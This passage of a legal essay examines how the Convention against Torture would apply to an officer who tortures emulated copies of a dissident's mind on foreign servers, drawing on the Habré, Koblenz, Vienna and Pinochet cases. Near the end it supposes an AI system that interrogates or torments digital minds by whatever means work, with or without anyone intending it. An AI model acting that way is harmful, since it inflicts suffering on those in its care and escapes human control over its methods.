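The German system could help the copies, because prosecutors can open a case without a complaint from the victim. But a victim has little recourse if prosecutors decline to act. They can refuse to open a case when the suspect is outside Germany and they do not expect him to come. In 2007 they declined to investigate Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, over the treatment of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and Guantánamo Bay.

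### Guengueng and others v Senegal

After Senegal's highest court ended the case against Habré in March 2001, seven victims complained to the UN Committee against Torture, the group of experts that monitors the Convention. One of them, Souleymane Guengueng, had spent more than two years in Habré's prisons. Article 22 of the Convention lets individuals complain about any state that has accepted the procedure, as Senegal had in 1996.

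The complainants wanted the Committee to find that Senegal had breached its duties to give its courts jurisdiction over torturers found on its territory and to prosecute or extradite Habré. They also asked that Senegal change its law, pay their legal costs, compensate them if it neither tried nor extradited him, and report back within 90 days.

Senegal replied that the Committee could not hear the seven complainants because Article 22 covers only people "subject to its jurisdiction", and they were Chadians allegedly tortured by other Chadians in Chad. The Committee rejected this objection in November 2001. It reasoned that the complainants were challenging Senegal's refusal to prosecute, and that they had accepted the authority of Senegal's courts by bringing their case there. It added that if states must be able to try torturers from anywhere, their jurisdiction must also extend to complainants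 like these.

Senegal also argued that the Convention set no deadline for passing the necessary laws. In its *Decision of the Committee against Torture under article 22 of the Convention* (17 May 2006), the UN Committee against Torture found that Senegal, a party since 1986, had far exceeded any reasonable time. It also held that the duty to prosecute does not depend on an extradition request, so Senegal was already in breach before Belgium requested Habré's extradition, and breached the Convention again by refusing. The Committee told Senegal to change its law and to prosecute or extradite him, and asked for a report within 90 days. It did not order compensation, but left the victims free to seek it in Senegal's courts.

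The Committee cannot enforce its decisions, as the victims acknowledged in their complaint. But some of the complaint's benefit came well before the decision. Two days after the victims complained, the Committee asked Senegal not to expel Habré and to prevent him from leaving except by extradition, and Senegal agreed.

Senegal later changed its law, though sources differ on when. The UN Committee against Torture heard during its follow-up that the government had passed legislation on universal jurisdiction in November 2006, while the Senegalese ambassador quoted in UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture examines report of Senegal* (2018) dated the amendment to 2007. When it reviewed Senegal again, the UN Committee against Torture (2019) welcomed the special court for Habré as part of the follow-up to the Guengueng decision. It is hard to know how much the Committee contributed, since the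 African Union and Belgium were also pressing Senegal to act.

The decision would help the copies if State C refused to pursue the officer. Under the Committee's reasoning, that refusal would be the breach, so it would not matter that the copies had suffered in State B and had never been to State C. Somebody would first have to bring their case before State C's courts, however. Article 22 also allows complaints "on behalf of" individuals, and under the Committee's rules another person can submit one if the victim cannot and that person can justify acting for them. The Committee would still have to accept that a copy is an "individual", which raises the same difficulty as "person" in the definition of torture.

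### What the victims contributed and what they risked

A prosecutor could not have taken Senegal to the Committee, because only victims and people acting for them can use Article 22. The victims could also pursue the case for longer than any official, since officials can be transferred. By the time they complained to the Committee, they had been preparing a case against Habré for more than ten years, and Guengueng had collected statements from hundreds of other survivors. The judge who charged Habré lost his post soon after Habré applied to have the case dismissed. The victims alleged political pressure, while Senegal said the change was part of a general reshuffle of judges.

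In the Koblenz trial, the co-plaintiffs got the charges changed. German law lets co-plaintiffs read the case files, question witnesses and ask the court to hear more evidence. The prosecutors had charged two cases of rape and sexual assault as isolated offences. The victims' lawyers argued that this misrepresented how systematic sexual violence was in Syrian detention, and in March 2021 the court reclassified the acts as crimes against humanity. In July 2021 victims' lawyers also asked the court to add enforced disappearance, but the verdict did not include it. Aboueldahab and Langmack count the narrow selection of charges among the trial's failures, though Langmack had worked at ECCHR on the team representing the co-plaintiffs.

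Survivors took serious risks to take part in these cases. According to Human Rights Watch, several witnesses in Germany and other European countries cancelled their testimony because they feared for their lives or their families'. One said Syrian intelligence officers had visited and threatened relatives in Syria before the hearing. Someone also leaked witnesses' names to the press. German courts can hear witnesses anonymously, by video or with the public excluded, but the Koblenz court mostly did not use these measures. In Chad, a police grenade wounded Jacqueline Moudeina, a lawyer for Habré's victims, at a demonstration in 2001.

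By contrast, Human Rights Watch found in 2006 that nobody had reported threats during the Spanish investigations. This is probably because the Argentine and Chilean dictatorships had ended, whereas Syria's intelligence services still worked for the same government during the Koblenz trial.

### What the officer could do to stop a complaint

Guengueng could spend ten years on his case because he remembered what had happened to him. If the officer restores each copy to its starting state every evening, the copy wakes up believing that it has just been scanned and has nothing to report. The abuse may still be torture, since the Convention does not require the victim to remember it. A human prisoner whose captors drugged him to erase his memory would also be a victim, but he might wake up with injuries and a missing week, and the copy would have neither.

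Suppose the officer leaves the memories alone and one copy finds a way to send a message. He can retaliate against the 999 other copies he holds, which share its past, without having to look for relatives. Even if the copy escapes to State C, he can start another from the original file and torture that one. Ordinary witness protection hides the witness, by withholding a name or moving a family, but it would be of little use here because the officer would still have a complete duplicate. The only real protection would be to seize or destroy every copy of the file, and State C's police can't do that on servers in State B.

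An AI system that talks to the public can tell thousands of people that it is suffering, but its statements alone are poor evidence that it is.

### Who could act for a digital victim

No country has created a way for anyone to represent a digital mind in a criminal case. The substitutes below extend existing institutions by analogy.

| Who would act | What the law would need | Who would be in control |
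|---|---|---|
| Any citizen | A popular action like the one Spain had before 2014 | Whoever can pay the lawyers |
| A court-appointed guardian | A power to appoint guardians for digital minds, including those abroad | The court, which chooses the guardian and can replace them |
| An ombudsman | A public office with power to inspect servers and file complaints | Whoever appoints and funds the office |
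| An escaped or exported copy | Nothing new for it to tip off the police; recognition as a victim for it to join the trial | Whoever owns the computer it runs on |
| The living original | A right to act for his copies, or proof that he is a victim himself | The original, if he is alive and free |

Allowing any citizen to bring a complaint requires the smallest change, because the complainant doesn't have to show that the victim has legal rights. It is also easy to misuse. According to a Spanish bill published in the official gazette of the Congreso de los Diputados (2025), certain groups use the popular action to attack political opponents. A company could likewise accuse a competitor of tormenting its software in order to have it investigated. Judges would need to filter out such cases. One possible test is whether the complainant is abusing the law. Spain's National Court applied this test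 to a genocide case brought by the Committee to Support Tibet and found no abuse.

Money would also affect which victims got help. Spain gave no legal aid for popular actions, so non-governmental organisations represented all the victims, and an organisation with a limited budget will prefer the case that makes its point best. Citizens can complain only about abuse they know of, and in the officer's case the person who knows is probably an employee of the hosting company.

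A guardian would owe loyalty to the victim rather than to a cause. Courts already appoint people to represent children and adults who can't conduct a case themselves. In the United States, a "next friend" can sometimes sue for them without being appointed. An attempt to extend this to an animal shows why the choice of representative matters. The campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued a photographer on behalf of a macaque that had taken pictures of itself with his camera. In 2018 a federal appeal court ruled that nobody could act as an animal's next friend without permission from Congress. The judges also criticised PETA for settling with the photographer and trying to drop the appeal, apparently to avoid a ruling that would damage its own interests.

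A court-appointed guardian with no connection to a campaign would avoid that conflict but face another, because the thousand copies may want different things after different interrogations. One might ask to be switched off at once, while another wants to stay running and testify. A single guardian could not argue for both, and a thousand guardians would be very expensive. The court could perhaps appoint one for each group of copies that agree, but only if somebody can reach the copies to ask what they want.

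An ombudsman could discover abuse that nobody had reported. The nearest model is the Optional Protocol to the Convention, a separate 2002 treaty under which states set up independent bodies that visit places of detention and speak to prisoners in private. For the copies, the ombudsman would have to be in State B, where the servers are, because State A is unlikely to let an independent inspector investigate its own security service. But the office would need large-scale access to private computers, and a government could use that access to spy on its citizens. An inspector who can open an emulated mind's files might also be able to read its thoughts.

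An escaped copy could start an investigation even if State C's law treated it as data. Police can act on a tip from any source, and they would not have to decide what the copy is before checking whether the servers exist. But the people who shelter it would have almost as much power over it as the officer had. They could run it a hundred times and send the police only the most moving statement, or remove a memory that weakened the case. The officer might also release an altered copy to discredit the real ones, or report the escaped copy to State B's police as stolen property.

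Suppose a sympathetic technician duplicates a digital mind after a month of torture and sends the duplicate abroad, and the duplicate then asks to join the officer's trial as a victim. The defence could argue that the officer never touched the duplicate, because it remembers the whole month but did not exist as a separate mind until the month was over. The better answer seems to be that both minds have an equal claim to have suffered that month's torture, since neither has any memory or trait from it that the other lacks, but no court has decided the point.

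The living original is the only candidate whom every court already recognises as a person. He could walk into a police station in State C, and he has an obvious reason to care. German law lets victims, and relatives of victims who have died, become co-plaintiffs. To qualify, he would have to show that the officer had tortured him too, or argue that deleting a copy kills it and that he counts as its family. He would know very little about what had happened on the servers. His interests might also conflict with those of the copies. They know all his secrets and may have told the officer some of them, so he might prefer that nobody ran them again. State A could arrest him, or threaten his family until he withdrew the complaint. If the abuser were a private operator, the original might have sold the operator the scan.

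The same objection applies to giving the right to bring a complaint to whoever pays for an emulated mind. In the television series that Marinotti and Lubin discuss in JURIST, the uploaded hero's girlfriend holds his account and decides what he buys, wears and eats. Uploads can turn only to their account holders, so he would have to complain to her even if she were the one mistreating him.

State C would probably do best to let anyone report the abuse of a digital mind, wherever it happens, and to require a judge to examine any report not found to be in bad faith. Once a case was open, an independent guardian could exercise, at the state's expense, the rights that the co-plaintiffs had in Koblenz. The original and any escaped copy could give evidence and join as victims in their own right, but neither could drop the case for the others. This would make it harder for a prosecutor to shelve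 the case or for a campaign group to settle it on its own terms. It would still depend on somebody outside the servers finding out about the abuse, and on the guardian reaching the copies before the officer deletes them.

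## Finding and holding the suspect

Once someone has complained about the thousand copies, State C's prosecutors need custody of the officer. The duty to extradite or prosecute depends on where the suspect is, so State C can arrest him on its territory before anyone has traced the rented servers, but he can avoid arrest by staying in his own country.

### The procedure in Articles 5 to 9

The five articles set out a sequence of steps:

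1. Establish jurisdiction. Under Article 5, a state must give its courts power over torture on its territory or on ships and aircraft registered there, and over torture by its own nationals. It can add torture of its nationals if it considers this appropriate. It must also cover any foreign suspect who is present and whom it does not extradite, and this last rule creates the universal jurisdiction.
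2. Secure the suspect. If the available information warrants it, Article 6 requires the state to take him into custody or use other legal measures to make sure he stays.
3. Hold a preliminary inquiry. The state must look into the facts immediately.
4. Notify the other states. Once it has detained him, the state must immediately tell the countries with a tie to the crime, including his own, and later say whether it intends to try him. He can also contact his country's representatives.
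5. Extradite him or submit the case. Article 7 contains this duty. Article 8 makes torture an extraditable offence under every extradition treaty between parties, and lets states without such a treaty use the Convention instead.
6. Help with evidence. Article 9 requires all parties to assist one another's proceedings.

A state has to complete the first step before any suspect arrives. Senegal had not done so when Habré's victims went to court in 2000, and this delayed all the later steps.

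Article 7 obliges a state to give the case to its prosecutors, but it doesn't require them to charge the suspect or a court to convict him. The prosecutors must decide as they would for any other serious crime, and they can't accept weaker evidence just because the torture happened abroad. If they study the file honestly and conclude that they couldn't prove the charge, the state has met its obligation.

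The drafters could hardly have required more, because a promise to convict would make the trial a sham. But a government can exploit the rule by sending the file to prosecutors who know they are supposed to drop it. Other states can then ask whether the same prosecutors would have dropped a domestic murder case on similar evidence. That comparison would be less useful in the officer's case. If State C's prosecutors closed the file because they couldn't prove that software suffers, it would be hard to show that they had acted in bad faith, because no ordinary crime raises the same difficulty.

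### Belgium v Senegal

Belgium sued Senegal at the International Court of Justice in February 2009, more than three years after it first requested Habré's extradition. It also asked the court to order Senegal to keep him under the control of its judicial authorities until the case ended. The court declined that May because Senegal had promised not to let him leave. It ruled on the case on 20 July 2012.

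Article 30 requires a party to the Convention to try negotiation, then ask for arbitration and wait six months, before it can go to the Court. Belgium had met these conditions for its main claims. But it had not accused Senegal of breaking customary international law before it sued, so the judges would not consider that claim. They also declined to rule on whether Senegal had breached Article 5, because Senegal had passed the laws it required by the time Belgium sued, and the two states no longer disagreed about them. The judges still held the delay against Senegal, because without those laws it could not carry out its duties under Articles 6 and 7.

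Belgium claimed the right to sue as a party to the Convention and as a state with a special interest in the case, because one of the people who had complained to its courts about Habré was a Belgian national. The majority accepted the first ground, reasoning that all parties share an interest in seeing the treaty obeyed, and did not rule on the second. Judge Xue Hanqin dissented, objecting that an interest in compliance is different from a right to sue over it. The Court has kept to the majority's view, using similar reasoning in 2022 to let The Gambia sue Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya.

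On the substance, the judges found that Senegal had breached the Convention in two ways. First, it did not open a preliminary inquiry as soon as it had reason to suspect Habré. Article 6(2) requires a state to open one as soon as it identifies a suspect on its territory. Senegal's later reforms did not cure the breach, because someone still had to establish the facts.

Senegal also breached Article 7(1) by failing to submit the case to its prosecutors. The judges explained that under "extradite or prosecute", prosecution is an obligation and extradition is an option that releases a state from it. So Senegal had to act whether or not anyone asked for Habré, as the Committee against Torture had already said in the Guengueng decision. It could refuse Belgium's request only if it took up the case itself.

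Senegal said that it lacked the money for such a large trial, that it had referred the matter to the African Union, and that the ECOWAS court had forbidden it to use its ordinary courts. The judges accepted none of these excuses. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a state can't use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. Otherwise any government could escape a treaty by leaving its own law unchanged. The Convention against Torture sets no deadline for a prosecution, but the judges held that its purpose requires the state to begin without delay.

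Senegal won a ruling that its duty to prosecute covered only torture committed after 26 June 1987, when the Convention came into force for it, even though the ban on torture is a peremptory norm. Habré ruled from June 1982 to December 1990, so the duty did not cover about five of his eight and a half years in power. Senegal could still try him for those years, as it later did, but Belgium could not require it to do so.

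The judges ordered Senegal to submit the case to its prosecutors "without further delay" if it did not extradite him. Senegal and the African Union agreed on the special court about a month later. The ruling probably helped, though Senegal had also elected a new president that spring.

Other states could use the same route against State C if it let the officer leave, but they would face two obstacles. First, State C may have opted out of Article 30 when it joined the Convention, as the United States and China did, in which case no other party could sue it this way. Second, the officer's conduct would have to be torture under the Convention. If "person" does not include a copy, State C's own law of 2045 might still allow it to try him, but the treaty would not oblige it to. A state arguing that customary international law required a trial would need another basis for the Court's jurisdiction.

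### Two Syrian officers in Vienna

Austria had the necessary laws and brought its two suspects to trial, but one of them left the country before his appeal was over.

The men had reached Austria by different routes. Khaled al-Halabi, a general, ran a branch of Syrian intelligence in Raqqa from 2009 to 2013, then fled to France and asked for asylum. taz's *Syrischer Foltergeneral vor Gericht* reports that the Israeli intelligence service Mossad asked Austria's domestic intelligence agency in 2015 to fetch him from France, and assured it that he was not a war criminal. Austrian prosecutors alleged that the two services had made a secret deal. But Boursorama's *A Vienne, deux tortionnaires syriens condamnés à huit ans de prison* (2026) reports that in 2023 a court gave senior Austrian officials the benefit of the doubt and acquitted them of improperly helping him get asylum.

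Musab Abu Rukba, the former head of criminal investigations for the police in Raqqa, came with smugglers in 2014. *Syrisches Folteropfer entsetzt*, an article in the Austrian magazine News, reports that he sat down to breakfast in a refugee camp opposite one of his alleged victims, who recognised him at once.

Neither man was found through the kind of official search the Convention seems to expect. Abu Rukba came to light by chance. Al-Halabi lived in Austria for years before his arrest although, if taz is right, officials there had arranged his arrival. Private organisations began collecting evidence against him in 2016, and the authorities arrested both men in December 2024. An intelligence service may not tell the police about a suspect if he is valuable as a source. The officer would be especially valuable, because he has questioned a dissident a thousand times and might be carrying the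 file.

The trial began on 1 June 2026, and the court heard 25 witnesses, 19 of them direct victims. On 6 July it sentenced each man to eight years for abusing 21 opponents of the Assad government between 2011 and 2013, and ordered them to pay the victims a total of €130,000. According to Boursorama, the court had jurisdiction because the defendants lived in Austria. Reports differ on whether it convicted Abu Rukba of torture or only of related offences such as bodily harm and sexual assault.

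Al-Halabi stayed in custody throughout, but Abu Rukba did not. The Vienna regional court had wanted to detain him as a flight risk, because Assad had just fallen and Abu Rukba no longer faced execution in Syria as a deserter. In mid-January 2025 the higher regional court dismissed this as speculation and ordered his release. It pointed out that he had lived in Austria since 2014, had known about the investigation for years without fleeing, and could expect trouble in Syria for having served the old government. The court set no conditions on his release, and he kept his passport.

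After the verdict, prosecutors did not ask the court to detain him. Their spokeswoman told News that the higher court had already ruled and that nothing had suggested he would flee. The higher court's spokeswoman answered that its decision was eighteen months old and that a long sentence is a further reason to suspect someone will flee. Each office had a reasonable explanation for leaving the matter to the other, and nobody reconsidered the flight risk after the verdict, when it was highest.

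A private investigator told News that Abu Rukba crossed from Turkey into Syria on 29 July, about three weeks after the verdict. Reuters' *Assad-era officer convicted in Austria returns to Syria a free man* reports that he reached his home town of Nawa in early August, where his family held a reception for him. Their invitation said he had been granted "release from prison", although he had been in custody only briefly.

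It is debatable whether he escaped. The prosecutor and both defendants had appealed, so the judgment was not final, and no court seems to have decided the appeals since. News' *Verurteilter syrischer Ex-Polizeichef wohl zurück in Syrien* points out that a non-final judgment did not bar him from travelling. The court's spokesperson told Reuters that he had broken no Austrian law or ruling by leaving.

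He was soon arrested in Syria. Dubian (2026), in *Seguridad Interna detiene en Daraa a exoficial del depuesto régimen sirio*, reported for Syria's state news agency SANA that security forces had announced the arrest on 15 August. Three days later SANA published a fuller statement, *قوى الأمن بدرعا تقبض على "مصعب أبو ركبة" بعد فراره من حكم*, with accusations of systematic torture and of entering Syria illegally, and news that he would go on trial. The higher court in Vienna had correctly judged that he risked prosecution in Syria, but it had wrongly expected that risk to keep him in Austria.

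Austria probably did not breach the Convention. Article 6 leaves the form of custody to national law and allows it only for as long as the state needs to start criminal or extradition proceedings. Austria had started criminal proceedings and obtained a conviction. The Convention has almost no rules on keeping a defendant in the country during an appeal, so a state can meet every requirement and the defendant can still flee. State C could guard against this by requiring its courts to reconsider custody after any conviction, whether or not prosecutors ask.

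### Extradition to and from Syria

While Assad was in power, extraditing a torture suspect to Syria would have meant returning him to the government he had worked for. The new government says it wants to punish such men, so extradition is now at least conceivable.

The Damascus trials of August 2026 show that finding and holding suspects remains difficult. On 11 August the Fourth Criminal Court sentenced Assad and seven others to death, but only one of the eight, the former security chief Atef Najib, was in court. A week later the same court sentenced Assad's cousin Wassim to death. Abdulghany (2026), in *A Verdict with No Public Record*, credits the court with the first Syrian rulings on criminal responsibility for the crimes of the Assad era. But he complains that by November it had not published its reasoned judgment, so nobody could properly assess the convictions. Only defendants who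 were present can appeal to Syria's highest court.

A European country would have several reasons to refuse a Syrian extradition request. In 1989 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not send Jens Soering, a German accused of murder, to Virginia while he risked years on death row. Britain extradited him after the United States promised that he would not face a capital charge. Syria could make a similar promise, but a foreign court would have to believe it, and in Assad's case Syria would have to set aside a sentence it has already announced. Courts also usually want assurance that a person convicted in his absence will get a new trial. Article 3 of the Convention also forbids extraditing anyone, including an accused torturer, to a country where he would be in danger of torture.

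None of this would let a suspect go free under the Convention. Extradition is only an option, so a state that can't extradite has to submit the case to its own prosecutors. The death sentences in Damascus therefore make trials like the one in Vienna more necessary, even though Syria now has courts willing to hear the cases.

Assad fled to Russia in December 2024. Russia is a party to the Convention, so under the reasoning in Belgium v Senegal it should at least open an inquiry into him, leaving aside any immunity he might claim, but it has shown no sign of doing so.

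Austria has the opposite problem with Abu Rukba, because Syria, like many countries, does not normally extradite its own nationals. In News' *Karner "froh" über Inhaftierung von syrischem Ex-Polizeichef*, the international lawyer Ralph Janik describes three options for the Austrian government. It could request Abu Rukba's extradition, which Janik thinks Syria would probably refuse. It could agree with Syria on a trial there and press for it to be fair. Or it could do nothing, which in his view would mean Austria did not take its own courts seriously. Few politicians wanted Abu Rukba back. The interior minister said he was glad about the arrest, and the Social Democrats opposed retrieving him. The Freedom Party said it did not want convicted criminals brought back either, but insisted that he serve his sentence, if necessary in Syria.

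Reuters' *Syria arrests Assad-era officer who fled Austria after conviction* said it was unclear what charges the officer would face. Article 9 requires Austria to help Syria with evidence, and Austria has the testimony of 19 victims. If the charges carried the death penalty, that testimony could help get him executed for crimes that brought him an eight-year sentence in Vienna. Austria might reasonably ask for a promise about the sentence before sending the files.

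State C could face the same difficulty if State A's government fell. A new government might want to try the officer, and its courts would be closer to the dissident, his family and the security service's archives. But if the new government planned to execute the officer, State C would probably have to keep the case.

### Where an offence on a server takes place

The officer gives his orders in State A, and the copies suffer on machines in State B. Courts have long dealt with crimes that cross borders. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship and eight people died. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled the next year that Turkey could try the French officer of the watch because his alleged negligence had its effects on the Turkish ship. Later treaties changed the rule for collisions, but states still apply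 the broader principle that a crime can happen both where someone acts and where the harm occurs.

Computer crime law follows the same idea. According to the official commentary on the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, a country has territorial jurisdiction if the attacked computer is there, even if the attacker is not. By analogy, State B could claim that the torture took place on its territory. So could State A and any other country where the officer started a session.

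In 2018 judges of the International Criminal Court ruled that it could have jurisdiction over the deportation of Rohingya from Myanmar to Bangladesh. Myanmar had never joined the court, but Bangladesh had, and part of the crime took place there because the victims had crossed the border. A cloud company might move a running copy of a digital mind between data centres in several countries without telling the customer. On similar reasoning, each of those countries could claim that part of the offence took place on its territory.

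The defence might reply that the data centre's location is an accident, since the customer often doesn't choose it and the copy experiences a simulated cell and knows nothing of State B. This is right about the copy's experience, but it is a poor reason to deny that the torture happened anywhere. A man who is drugged and carried over a border doesn't know which country he is in either, and the police there can still investigate what his captors do to him.

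State C does not need to settle any of this before it arrests the officer. Under Article 5(2) his presence is enough, so it would not matter if the company had moved the copies every night or could not say where they had been. Prosecutors would still want to find out, because if even one copy had run for an hour on a machine in State C, they could also rely on ordinary territorial jurisdiction and apply domestic law to that hour without any treaty. This would help most against the private operator, since the Convention doesn't cover him.

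State C has to notify the state where the torture took place, so the location would also affect which state can request the officer's extradition. State B is unlikely to request it if its law treats the copies as data.

### Arresting the officer in State C

Suppose the officer lands in State C in 2050 for a week's holiday. The Convention sets no minimum stay, so even an hour between flights is enough for it to apply. Pinochet was only visiting London when British police arrested him. But a short visit leaves very little time, compared with the ten years investigators had in Abu Rukba's case. Before the officer leaves, the police must learn that he is there, match him to the complaint and persuade a judge to detain him.

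Custody would have to cut off the officer's access to the digital minds as well as keep him in the country. Someone who tortures humans loses access to his prisoners once he is in a foreign cell, but the officer could continue from any connected device, and automated interrogations could continue without him. If a judge released him before trial and took only his passport, he might resume the abuse from home. The judge would need to ban him from using the servers, and State C would need State B's help to enforce the ban.

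The duty to notify could do real harm in this case. Because the officer is a national of State A, State C must immediately tell State A that it has detained him and why. His colleagues could then delete the copies within minutes. In an ordinary torture case, a government that hears of an arrest can also destroy records and threaten witnesses, but it can rarely get rid of every victim that quickly. The duty begins only when State C detains the officer, so State C could watch him quietly while it asked State B to freeze the servers, and arrest him afterwards. If State B was slow to answer, he might leave State C before the arrest.

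State A would probably ask for him back. Its request might look proper, since it is his home state and could promise to investigate him. State C can refuse and submit the case to its own prosecutors, as some of the Convention's drafters wanted. The main difficulty would be the pressure State A could put on State C's government.

If copies are not "persons" under the Convention, State C could not rely on most of these provisions. Its own law might still let it arrest and try the officer, but State B would have no duty under Article 9 to provide evidence, and Article 8 would not make the offence extraditable. The prosecution would depend on any other agreements between the two countries. A state that wanted to protect digital minds might therefore do better to persuade other parties to accept a shared reading of "person" than to write an ambitious law on its own.

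### Suspects out of reach

Nearly all the suspects in these cases came within reach of foreign police because they had lost power or their place in the system. Habré's enemies had overthrown him. Anwar R., al-Halabi and Abu Rukba had all left Syria during the war. Pinochet had stepped down, though he still felt safe enough to travel. An officer whose government is secure may never need to leave the country, and torturing by remote control wouldn't require him to travel.

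| Where the abuser is | What the Convention requires | The main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Living in State C | An inquiry, custody or other measures if warranted, then extradition or submission to prosecutors | Prosecutors may doubt that they can prove suffering |
| Changing planes in State C | The same | He may leave before police identify him |
| At home in State A, a party | State A must submit the case itself | State A employs him |
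| In a country outside the Convention | Nothing | Other states can only apply pressure or use another treaty |
| Running as software, with no body | Nothing clear | Nobody has agreed where software is present or how to detain it |

The first four rows all assume that torturing a copy is an offence under the Convention, or that someone wants to treat it as one.

A state can start work before a suspect arrives. Under the Convention, its duty to act begins when the suspect is present in its territory, but Article 5(3) leaves states free to claim wider powers under their own law. Spain sought Pinochet while he was in London, and Belgium issued its warrant for Habré while he was in Dakar. State C could likewise investigate the officer, issue a warrant and ask other countries to arrest him if he travelled. This would at least confine him to State A and countries friendly to it. It would also keep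 the case file current, so that even a week's holiday abroad might give the authorities enough time to detain him.

Some countries go further and try people in their absence. In May 2024 a Paris court sentenced three senior Syrian officials in absentia to life imprisonment over the deaths of a father and son who were French and Syrian nationals. Such a trial gives victims a public hearing, but nobody cross-examines their witnesses on the defendant's instructions, and the conviction may not stand if he is later caught. A trial in absentia would be especially unsatisfying in the officer's case, because the court would be deciding for the first time whether a copy can be a victim, and the person with the most to gain from arguing that it can't would be absent.

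A private operator has more choice than the officer about where to live, because he isn't tied to a government post. He can settle in any country that treats digital minds as property and run his business from there. Habré had to find a president willing to take him in, but the operator needs only a country that hasn't yet passed a law protecting digital minds, and at first that would be nearly all of them.

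The procedure fails more completely if the abuser is software. Suppose State A's security service builds an AI system, gives it the dissident's scan and tells it to find out what he knows by whatever means work. Investigators should look first for the people responsible. The Convention covers officials who instigate torture or consent to it, and an official who gave that order can be arrested when travelling abroad. This would deal with the cases most like ordinary torture, in which a person had a purpose and chose a tool for it.

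This model would not deal with a system that began to torment copies of digital minds without anyone intending or noticing it. The Convention against Torture refers to a "person alleged to have committed" torture, and current criminal law does not treat an AI system as a person who can commit a crime. Even if a future law did, a state would have to decide whether the system was present in its territory. It could treat software as present wherever a machine is running it, just as a company can be present wherever it has an office. But a system might run in six countries at once and leave any of them in seconds. If thousands of people had downloaded it, it would be present almost everywhere, and nearly every party to the Convention would owe the same duty.

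Police who seize one server have not detained a digital suspect if another copy is running elsewhere, and it isn't obvious that the other copy is the same suspect. Suppose the officer had his brain scanned after the torture and then died. The emulation would remember everything he did and might well do it again, but it did not exist at the time. People who think memory and character make someone the same person over time would put the emulation on trial, but on the view that a person is a particular living body, the suspect is dead. A court that lets a duplicated victim claim for the month of torture it remembers will find it hard to explain why a duplicated torturer should not answer for that month.

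## Overcoming official immunity

Once the officer is in custody, State A can try to stop the case before anyone hears evidence. It can argue in State C's courts that he was doing his job when he questioned the copies, and that one state's judges should not try another state's official acts. If the judges agree, they have to release him, regardless of what the copies are or how much they suffered. Pinochet nearly escaped extradition on this ground. The judges who refused him immunity relied mainly on the torture treaty, so their reasoning helps digital victims only if the treaty covers digital minds.

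### Personal and functional immunity

Personal immunity protects heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers from all foreign criminal process while they hold office. It covers their private acts and anything they did before taking office. It exists so that they can travel and do their jobs without the risk of arrest abroad.

In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for the Congolese foreign minister, Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, over speeches in 1998 that allegedly incited people to kill Tutsis. He became foreign minister after the speeches and had left the post by the time the International Court of Justice ruled in February 2002. The Court still held that the warrant had violated his immunity and told Belgium to cancel it. It found no exception to this immunity in customary law for a serving foreign minister suspected of war crimes or crimes against humanity.

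Functional immunity protects officials from foreign prosecution for acts done in an official capacity, even after they leave their jobs. It covers fewer acts than personal immunity but many more people, since a prison guard can claim it as well as a president. The theory is that the act was the state's, so a court that tries the official is trying his government. In 1840, for example, New York arrested Alexander McLeod, a Canadian deputy sheriff, over a British raid on an American steamer in which a man had died. Britain replied that the raid was a public act for which no individual should answer. The American government accepted the principle, but New York tried McLeod anyway, and a jury acquitted him.

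Pinochet had left office by 1998, so only functional immunity could protect him. In the final House of Lords ruling, Lord Browne-Wilkinson explained that any immunity belonged not to Pinochet but to Chile, which had joined the case as a party to defend it. A state can therefore give up a former official's immunity against his wishes.

### The first ruling and Lord Hoffmann

On 28 October 1998 the High Court quashed the warrant for Pinochet's arrest because it held that a former head of state was immune for what he had done in office. The Crown Prosecution Service, acting for Spain, appealed to the House of Lords.

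On 25 November the Lords ruled against him by three votes to two. Lord Nicholls, in the majority, reasoned that the immunity protects only functions that international law recognises as those of a head of state, and that torture and hostage-taking are not among them. Lord Steyn pointed out that on the High Court's view, Hitler's order to exterminate the Jews would have been an official act. Lord Slynn and Lord Lloyd dissented because they thought that a criminal act could still be an act of government, and that states had not yet agreed to a general exception for international crimes.

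Lord Hoffmann was the third judge in the majority. Amnesty International had argued against immunity at the hearing, and Pinochet's lawyers later established that Hoffmann was an unpaid director and the chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled. His wife also worked for Amnesty. He had not told the parties about his own position. Nobody alleged actual bias, but on 15 January 1999 five other law lords gave their reasons for setting the decision aside. They held that the rule against being a judge in one's own cause covers a judge who helps run an organisation campaigning for one side, as well as a judge with money at stake.

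In a trial over digital minds, the same rule could disqualify the judges who know most about the subject. They may be the ones who have joined groups campaigning for or against legal protection, and they would have to withdraw if their group took part in the case.

Seven judges heard the appeal again from 18 January. The Home Secretary had already let the extradition proceedings continue, relying partly on the decision the Lords had since set aside. On 24 March the judges ruled against immunity for torture by six votes to one.

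### The argument from the Convention

Lord Browne-Wilkinson's reasoning for the majority can be set out in five steps:

1. A former head of state keeps functional immunity for official acts, as any other former official does.
2. Under the Convention, torture always involves a public official or someone else acting in an official capacity.
3. If torture counts as an official act for the purposes of immunity, then the immunity protects the head of state who ordered it and every subordinate who carried it out.
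4. States could then usually carry out their duty to extradite or prosecute a foreign torturer only if his own government agreed.
5. States can't have built this system intending it to fail, so functional immunity doesn't apply to torture between states that have joined the Convention.

Lord Millett said that no rational system of justice can allow an immunity with exactly the same scope as the crime.

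The argument has limits. It applies only if the states involved have joined the treaty, so Lord Browne-Wilkinson thought that Pinochet lost his immunity only on 8 December 1988, when Britain became the last of the three countries to ratify. It doesn't remove personal immunity, since a treaty can still work if prosecutors have to wait until a president leaves office. It also applies only to crimes that are official by definition. Private people commit most murders, so most murders can still be prosecuted even if officials are immune. The charge of plotting to murder someone in Spain remained in the case after the dispute over dates, but the ruling left Pinochet immune from it.

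### Lord Goff's dissent

Lord Goff agreed that states can give up immunity by treaty, but he thought they must do so expressly. The Torture Convention does not mention immunity, whereas the Genocide Convention of 1948 states that rulers can be punished. Delegates negotiated the Torture Convention for about seven years, and he saw no sign in the records that any of them had discussed removing immunity. He found it hard to believe that so many governments had given up such a valuable protection by implication.

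He also disputed the fourth step, arguing that the Convention would have some effect even with the immunity intact, because a torturer's own state could still try him or waive his immunity so that another state could. This is true, but the treaty would then depend on the consent of the government its drafters distrusted, and would work only after that government had fallen or changed its mind.

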